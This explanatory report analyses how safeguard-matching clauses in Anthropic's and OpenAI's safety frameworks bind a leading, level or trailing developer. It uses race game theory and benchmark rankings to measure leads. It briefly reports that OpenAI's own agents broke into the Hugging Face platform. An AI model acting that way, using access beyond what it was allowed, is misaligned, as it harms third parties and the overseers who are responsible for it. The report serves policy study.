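# Leading and trailing AI developers under safeguard-matching clauses

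## Safety races, leaders and matching clauses

A matching clause is a published term in an AI developer's safety policy that makes the developer's safeguards depend on those of its rivals. The developer may promise to keep a safeguard for as long as its rivals keep theirs, or reserve the right to loosen one if a rival lacks it. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of such terms, one of which applies only while Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic justifies these terms by pointing to a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all acted but nobody gains by acting alone. The risk from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others press on, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

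The simplest standard game theory models of this kind of problem assume two equal competitors, but AI developers are seldom equal. A clause that restrains a company with a close rival may hardly restrain one that is far ahead, or the reverse may be true.

### Safety frameworks and what they cost

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, publish documents on how they will test for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. The titles vary, so this report calls them all safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation, first proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and counts twelve, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and pair them with safeguards. If tests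 show that a model has reached a threshold, its developer must add protections, such as guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or blocking dangerous requests.

OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place earlier, during development. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy had both kinds of condition. The company would pause if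 it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, given the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

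Safeguards take time, as OpenAI found in the second half of 2026. After its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Monitoring also uses computing power, adding about 20% to the computation that OpenAI monitors. On a fixed budget, that leaves roughly a sixth less for the monitored work (a calculation from OpenAI's figure). By November, the company was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model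 releases".

Anthropic also gave up time when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur cites the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that six weeks is a lot because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks while its rivals carry on loses about half its lead.

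That loss matters only if being first is valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the usual first-mover advantages, such as customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the first mover's research and mistakes. When latecomers do better, the pressure to skimp on safety largely goes away. Their analysis, like most work on AI races, concerns the case where being first is at least moderately valuable.

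### Two equal developers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two equally capable developers, A and B, are competing to build a system. Each can restrain itself by keeping its full safeguards, or race by dropping some of them for speed. The first to finish a system that causes no disaster gets a prize worth 6 units.

The safety level is the probability that the winner's system causes no disaster. Suppose it is 1 if both developers restrain themselves, and each then has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it is sure to win, but the safety level falls to two thirds. If both race, the odds are even again, and the pressure lowers the safety level to one third. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and for now so is a rival's victory.

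An expected payoff is the average value of a choice, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If both developers keep their safeguards (mutual restraint), each gets ½ × 1 × 6 = 3. If only one races, it gets ⅔ × 6 = 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets ½ × ⅓ × 6 = 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
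|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, and so both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

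In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, arguing that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and especially on two of the assumptions above. One is enmity, or how much worse a developer rates a rival's safe success than its own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The table sets enmity at 1. If it is 0.5 instead, a rival's safe win is worth 3 to the loser. Each developer then gets 4.5 when both hold back, more than the 4 it would get by racing alone. Against a rival that races, it gets 2 by holding back and 1.5 by racing too, so neither developer has a reason to race. With the other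 numbers unchanged, the dilemma appears only when enmity exceeds two thirds.

The other assumption is that arriving sooner has no value in itself. If speed does have value, mutual racing may be better for both developers unless disaster is likely enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game. In each round, the players earn 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe, so without risk there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, mutual safety is better for both only when the accumulated risk of unsafe play can rise above about 13%.

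Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that racing is a problem over a wider range of risks. In their model, developers meet in pairs and imitate whichever strategy earns more, and an unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the race is short, racing is better for everyone when the chance of a setback is below 33%, and safe development spreads by itself when the chance is above 78%. Between those levels, racing takes over even though everyone would do better to be safe. Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how large the danger is.

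### A promise to match

Suppose B announces that it will restrain itself as long as A does and will race as soon as A races. If A believes this and B can respond at once, A cannot get the outcome worth 4. A gets 1 if it races, because B then races too, and 3 if it restrains itself. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the general point that in a prisoner's dilemma, one player's commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does can be enough to achieve cooperation.

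The argument depends heavily on B's commitment. A threat is credible if the party making it would still prefer to carry it out when the time came. B's threat to race is credible because, if A races, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B's pledge to hold back is less credible because, if A holds back, B gets 4 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it. A binding contract would solve this problem. A company's own policy is weaker because the company can amend it (at Anthropic, with the board's approval). A should therefore make the same promise, so that B too can expect 1 from racing instead of 4.

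A threat can deter A from racing even if A doubts that B will carry it out. If A thinks B will respond with probability *q*, racing is worth 4 − 3*q* to A, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one third.

The payoffs also depend on how quickly B responds. Suppose B takes a tenth of the race to notice that A has dropped its safeguards and to drop its own, and that payoffs build up evenly over time. A then gets payoffs at a rate of 4 for a tenth of the race and 1 for the rest, for a total of 1.3, and B gets 0.9.

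| | B matches | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| **A races** | 1.3, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

The promise removes the payoffs of 4 and 0. As the response gets quicker, 1.3 and 0.9 both approach 1, leaving the developers to choose between 3 each and 1 each. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers match and one in which both race. The promise makes the better equilibrium stable but doesn't eliminate the worse one.

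*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting: greed, the wish to exploit a partner who cooperates, and fear of being the only one who cooperates. A prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, while a stag hunt involves only fear. How much fear remains depends on how long B takes to respond. With the numbers in the second table, A should match if it sees more than about a 6% chance that B will match too. If B took half the race to respond, A would need a 50% chance, and if B took two thirds of the race, matching would never be the better choice. A lone cooperator can also lose far more than in this example. In the stag hunt used as a test case in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), two stag hunters get 4 each, but a stag hunter whose partner hunts the hare loses 10. By the same calculation, a player in that game should hunt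 the stag only if about 92% sure that the other will too.

Askell and colleagues name five things that help companies cooperate: trust between them, a large shared gain (the 3 in the first table), a small loss for whoever cooperates alone (the 0), a small gain for whoever defects alone (the 4) and a large shared loss if everybody defects (the 1). A promise to match promptly reduces the loss from cooperating alone and the gain from defecting alone. It doesn't change the shared gain or the shared loss, and it requires the companies to have some trust in each other already.

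The model of Han and colleagues gives a reason for caution about the word "prompt". One of its strategies is a simple matcher, which starts out safe and then copies whatever the other developer did last. In long races, where steady earnings outweigh the final prize, safe developers and matchers prevailed. In short races, adding the matcher made no difference. The likely reason is that the matcher copies one round late. From then on both developers move at the same speed, so the unsafe developer keeps its lead, finishes first and takes the whole prize. Losing one round matters little if payoffs build up evenly, but it can decide the race if nearly everything depends on finishing first.

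### When one developer is ahead

A head start of one round is already a small lead, and real developers begin with leads of their own. The leader is the developer whose most capable system is ahead of every rival's. A laggard is a developer whose most capable system is behind the leader's, and the capability gap is the distance between them, measured in months or in points on an index. Neither table includes a capability gap. In both, the developers have even odds when they behave alike and lose the same amount when restraint breaks down, and the response hurts whichever developer started the race.

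It is unclear how a matching clause works when one developer is ahead. A leader may be so far ahead that it would win even with its safeguards in place, in which case a laggard that races does it little harm, and racing in response might harm it more. A laggard may be tempted to undercut the leader by lowering its own safety level below the leader's in order to overtake. Its threat to match may also fail to deter the leader, who would win that race too. Askell and colleagues point to research on perpetual races in which a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed the larger its lead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading company can draw others more strongly towards better safety practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

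Analysis of a particular clause starts with its wording, because a term may require different things of a developer that is ahead, level or behind. The next step is to establish who is ahead and by how much, since a duty that depends on a lead is only as reliable as the measurement of that lead. The payoffs can then be recalculated to find who is tempted to cut safety and whether a developer that threatens to match would follow through. The analysis must also account for time, because a leader that waits may lose its lead. This reasoning is then checked against what developers have actually done when safeguards and speed conflicted. The last step is to redraft the clause.

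## What published clauses ask of a developer that is ahead, level or behind

Some matching clauses start from a strict rule and let the developer relax it if a rival's safeguards are weak. Others start from a weaker rule and require the developer to do more if its rivals' safeguards are strong. The difference matters most when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because it must then keep to the strict rule under the first kind of clause but has to do no more than the weaker rule requires under the second.

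The verb in a clause also matters, because a developer that says it "will" act has made a promise, while one that says it "may" act has only raised the possibility. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the wording of OpenAI's safety framework demands, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses. They concluded that the framework guaranteed no risk mitigation practices.

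### Clauses that loosen a safeguard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, issued in May 2025, combined a strict rule with a loosening clause. The rule concerned ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the protections Anthropic required once a model could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put these in place immediately, it promised to use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

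The exception was in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Because the footnote concerned amendments, the board would have to approve the change.

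The footnote's wording helped a leader as well as a laggard, because it applied even if a rival with weak safeguards was only "on track to imminently pass" the threshold. It also did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The footnote is word for word the same in version 2.1, which Anthropic issued in March 2025, but the safeguard itself changed between the two versions. Version 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its models' capabilities did not warrant protection against them, and it gave no reason that involved rivals. A matching clause governs only the loosening that a developer justifies by pointing to its rivals, so it does not apply when a developer loosens a safeguard because it has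 revised its view of the threat.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from February 2026, an Anthropic employee writes that the policy had always contained language of this kind, but concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself permanently.

OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Four conditions apply:

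- OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

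The clause takes effect only when a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards, so the first developer to reach a dangerous level must meet its usual requirements. When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the clause could have helped it only if a rival had already released such a system. Otherwise, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) committed the company to halt further development of Astra until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.

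A rival that develops a dangerous system but keeps it in house does not trigger the clause either. This matters at the Critical level, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development. A rival could skip those safeguards, use its model to speed up its research and overtake OpenAI without releasing the model.

The condition on overall risk is also harder for a leader to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model enables 10 groups to carry out a serious attack. If OpenAI's model is about as capable, relaxing its safeguards helps mostly the same 10 groups and adds little risk. If OpenAI's model is more capable and would enable 25, relaxing its safeguards adds 15. Trailing developers meet the condition more easily, but their small additions can accumulate. If five developers each add one group, together they raise the total from 10 to 15, though each could claim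 its own share was slight.

OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, so it cannot undercut that rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 (none) to 1 (full), OpenAI normally requires 0.9 and a rival releases a system at 0.4. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 0.5 but not to 0.3. If the rival had the same clause, it could not lower its own in reply, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. Under Anthropic's 2025 footnote, two developers could in principle have taken turns undercutting each other. OpenAI's clause still sets a minimum only as high as the weakest rival's safeguards, so if a rival releases a model with none, almost any safeguard is enough.

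The full framework puts this clause under "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that a system adds to what already exists. OpenAI uses a different comparison to decide which capabilities to guard against. It counts only harms that nobody could cause in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI and with the tools available in, for example, 2021. OpenAI says that Meta's safety framework partly informed its criteria. Anthropic used a similar fixed comparison in 2025, measuring help with weapons against the online resources of 2023.

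Measuring added risk from a fixed date treats leading and trailing developers alike, because a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous after a rival releases a model that has it. If developers instead measured added risk against the best system on the market, a trailing developer's model would seldom add any, and that developer might never reach a threshold.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk sufficiently. The rule has no exception for what rivals do, so OpenAI would still have to satisfy it even if it used its competitor clause. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, which makes the rule less strict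 than it sounds.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document that largely dates from 2023. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical. It is unclear whether the rewritten version keeps the April 2025 competitor clause.

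### Anthropic's terms since February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its strict rule and footnote, arguing that it could not keep to the strict rule alone while others went ahead. The new policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. Appendix A lists the circumstances in which Anthropic will do more, in three terms that can be called the lead, parity and upgrade terms. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the wording of these terms from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) but changes the definition of a key phrase.

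The lead term applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Under its recommendations, Anthropic would have to argue that even teams backed by the most powerful states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It would have to argue the same about malicious employees, including the chief executive, and also that training has not given the model dangerous goals or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own.

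The lead term requires Anthropic to delay if its rivals are far enough behind, whatever safeguards they have. The duty begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A rival that hides its progress can therefore prevent the duty from starting. The policy gives no figure for "soon" or for a "significant" lead.

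The parity term covers every competitor that has developed a highly capable model or soon will. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and it will delay its own highly capable models until it can. Anthropic makes its own best effort to assess its rivals' safeguards, and it admits elsewhere in the policy that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

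The upgrade term covers more situations but requires less of Anthropic. It applies at any level of capability when Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has introduced a significantly better protection against one of Anthropic's priority risks, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the protection, but it need not delay anything. A competitor with poor safeguards overall can still trigger the term if one of them is significantly better than Anthropic's.

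The lead and parity terms both depend on the phrase "highly capable", which refers to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

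Anthropic has redefined this threshold since February. The original threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In July, Anthropic added that a constant or slowing pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If other sources of progress fell to half their former strength and AI doubled the result, the overall pace would stay the same and the promise to delay would not take effect. Both terms also leave out a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate research, however far ahead its developer is.

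### The three positions compared

The table shows how the two companies' wording applies to a developer that is ahead, level or behind. The Anthropic entries assume highly capable models. The OpenAI entries use the April 2025 clause and assume that a weak rival that is level or ahead has already released its system. The upgrade term never requires a delay and can apply in any row.

| Position | Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
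|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, no rival close | Strong or weak | Must delay until it can argue that risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant | Usual requirements |
| Ahead, rivals close | All strong | Must match or exceed them, delaying if needed | Usual requirements |
| Ahead, rivals close | At least one weak | No duty to delay | Usual requirements until a weak rival releases a comparable system |
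| Level | All strong | Must match or exceed them, delaying if needed | Usual requirements |
| Level | At least one weak | No duty to delay | May loosen under four conditions |
| Behind | All strong | Must match or exceed them once its own model is highly capable | Usual requirements |
| Behind | At least one weak | No duty to delay | May loosen under four conditions |

Both companies have more freedom when they are level with or behind a rival with weak safeguards than when they are far ahead of it. Anthropic's stricter duty to delay, however, applies only when its lead is large. If such a rival is close behind, Anthropic has no more duty to delay than if the rival had already caught up.

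Suppose a developer reaches a new level in January and needs six months to build the safeguards, while a rival with weak safeguards will release an equally capable system in April. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer must meet its usual requirements until April and may then consider the four conditions. Under Anthropic's wording, the duty to delay depends on how long "soon" is. If "soon" includes three months, the lead term does not apply in January, so Anthropic has no duty to delay. If it means only one month, Anthropic must delay until its lead is no longer significant, which will probably happen before the safeguards are ready. Amodei's remark that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart suggests the lead term may seldom apply.

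The parity term applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one weak rival is enough to stop it from applying. Only developers at or near the threshold count, so a careless company far behind has no effect. As an illustration, if each rival independently had an 80% chance of giving such evidence, the term would apply 80% of the time with one relevant rival and about 33% of the time with five (0.8 to the fifth power). The chances may not be independent, and a law that made every developer publish its case for safety would raise them all together.

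Uncertainty about a rival can keep both terms from applying. If Anthropic suspects that a secretive rival is close, it lacks the clear evidence that the lead term requires. If it also cannot see the rival's safeguards, it lacks the strong evidence that the parity term requires. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often not have enough information to know which case applies and will have to use its best judgment.

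### When neither delay term applies

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing despite them. One reason it may give is that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If it gives this reason while it considers industry-wide risk high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

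If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an outside body that the board consults on changes to the policy. The 2025 footnote is gone, but the policy still contains a loosening clause in another form.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
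|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals must have done | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Contributed to a high level of industry-wide risk |
| Added risk | Anthropic expects its own share to be small | Must not meaningfully increase overall risk | Anthropic must explain how rivals' systems affected its decision |
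| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall risk | Acknowledge the adjustment | Publish the analysis, with some redactions |
| Minimum relative to the rival | None | More protective than the rival | None |
| Final approval | Board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, with board oversight | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic now requires more people to approve the argument, while OpenAI sets a firmer limit on the result. Matching promises work poorly when rivals are slow to notice a change, and a rival that wants to match Anthropic may have to wait for information. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its last Risk Report or to report significant departures, generally in a later one, so it could take up to about six months to disclose a weaker safeguard.

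Other protections do not depend on rivals. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 against its models helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and to apply them to more uses as models become able to help design new types. Its unconditional plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must show every section to at least one outside reviewer, though it may divide the sections among several.

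Anthropic's most demanding standards are in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate research, these include security at roughly the fourth level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic calls the goals in its published safety roadmap public targets and says they are "not hard commitments".

The recommendations also give developers a reason for mutual restraint. Anthropic bases the security requirement on the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers within such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another. Depending on who remained outside, joining could make the safeguards cheaper.

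Anthropic may pause even when no term requires it to. It added a sentence to this effect when it revised the February version of Appendix A in April. Anthropic now says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover. The sentence creates no duty, and Anthropic described the April revision as mostly a clarification, but the sentence may weaken the appendix as a deterrent. In the earlier example of two equal developers, the threat to race deters a rival only if the rival thinks the chance of a response is above one third. The more seriously rivals take Anthropic's willingness to pause alone, the lower they will think that chance is.

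## Establishing who is ahead and by how much

Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant lead" is useful only if somebody can tell whether the lead exists. The policy doesn't specify how to measure the lead or who should judge it.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic therefore decides for itself when its promises to delay begin to apply. It must also judge whether rivals are near the same threshold, without being able to test their internal systems.

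The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which presumably include what counts as a significant lead. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has to agree that the lead has ended, although the company could gain commercially from ending a delay.

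There are some checks. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version and can report suspected breaches anonymously. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review covers only the policy's procedures. Anthropic must publish a comparison with competitors when it points to rivals' risks, but not when it decides that its lead is no longer significant.

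### Two public rankings

Outsiders can check a claimed lead against public rankings that combine many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on over 50 benchmarks, and some of the results come from the developers themselves.

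Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, publishes the Intelligence Index. Version 5, introduced in October, has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Scores on the two indices are not comparable, but both should rank models similarly if they measure the same thing.

| 2026 | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) 161.3, Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) 161.0 | Claude Fable 5 64.9, nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's model |
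| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) 166, Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) 164 | Both 53 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) hold the top two places | Claude Fable 5.2 65, GPT-6.2 Astra about 62 |

In June the two indices had different leaders, partly because Epoch AI had scored GPT-5.5 Pro, while Artificial Analysis named the ordinary GPT-5.5 as the closest rival. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Fable 5 was just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 2.4 points ahead of the ordinary version.

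The September scores come from Artificial Analysis and from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which also breaks the Epoch index down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering is closer than mathematics to the work covered by Anthropic's threshold, so the overall leader may not be the company closest to automating AI research.

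Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the latest rankings, from November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they top Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 60. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2's score as 65.

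That three-point lead depends on how much computation the model may use on each task. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its "max" setting, and that the top models tie at 62 when Fable runs one step lower. Artificial Analysis found in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Anthropic's threshold also limits what replacing its researchers may cost.

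In a third ranking, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put a different model first, GPT-6.2 Astra, though they judged it bad at software engineering. They used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research.

The choice of tests can change the size of a gap as well as the order. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its tests, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and 50 in September, after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

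A company could also lead every ranking and still be far from "highly capable" in Anthropic's sense, the threshold at which the lead term starts to apply. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

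These figures describe models, so they understate how long a company stays ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but several of those changes were from one OpenAI model to the next. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and together the two models kept the company ahead for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also led for about seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. The 194-day and seven-month figures are calculated from Epoch AI's dates.

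Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead has passed from one company to another. If that count runs to November 2026, the average turn in the lead works out to about twelve weeks.

Some changes at the top may also be too small to mean anything. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, so the history can shift slightly.

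### From points to months

A company deciding whether it can wait needs to know its lead in time. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and dividing a gap in points by that rate gives a rough lead in time. In September, OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by two points overall, which comes to a little over seven weeks. Fable led by three points in software engineering, which comes to about eleven weeks if scores there rise at the same rate.

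The margin of error is much larger than either lead. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to about ten months of progress at 14 points a year. The gap between two models may be more certain than either score, because both are scored on many of the same tests, but a lead of a few weeks is still hard to establish.

The second method is to find when the leader first reached a rival's current level. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points would be a lag of almost seven months.

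The two methods can disagree because the top score moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.4. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. The best closed model on 20 April was 6.5 points ahead of Kimi, or five to six months at the usual rate of progress. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 9.9 points, or more than eight months. Kimi was still five months behind by the second method, which looks back to when the top score passed Kimi's level (calculated from Epoch AI's scores).

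The lag varies by country and by subject too. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). On the October version of the Intelligence Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall and scored about half as high as the leading models on two difficult tests, one of scientific work and one of knowledge and reasoning. Yet it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests. A developer that is well behind overall may therefore be level or ahead in the ability a clause covers.

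A lag measured after the event is also of limited use to Anthropic, because it shows only how long rivals took last time. The lead term depends on whether a competitor will "soon" develop a comparable model.

### Systems that the rankings miss

Public rankings cover models that outsiders can test, but the term "lead" also covers models that a company has developed but not released. Epoch AI's June data include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, but neither has a score.

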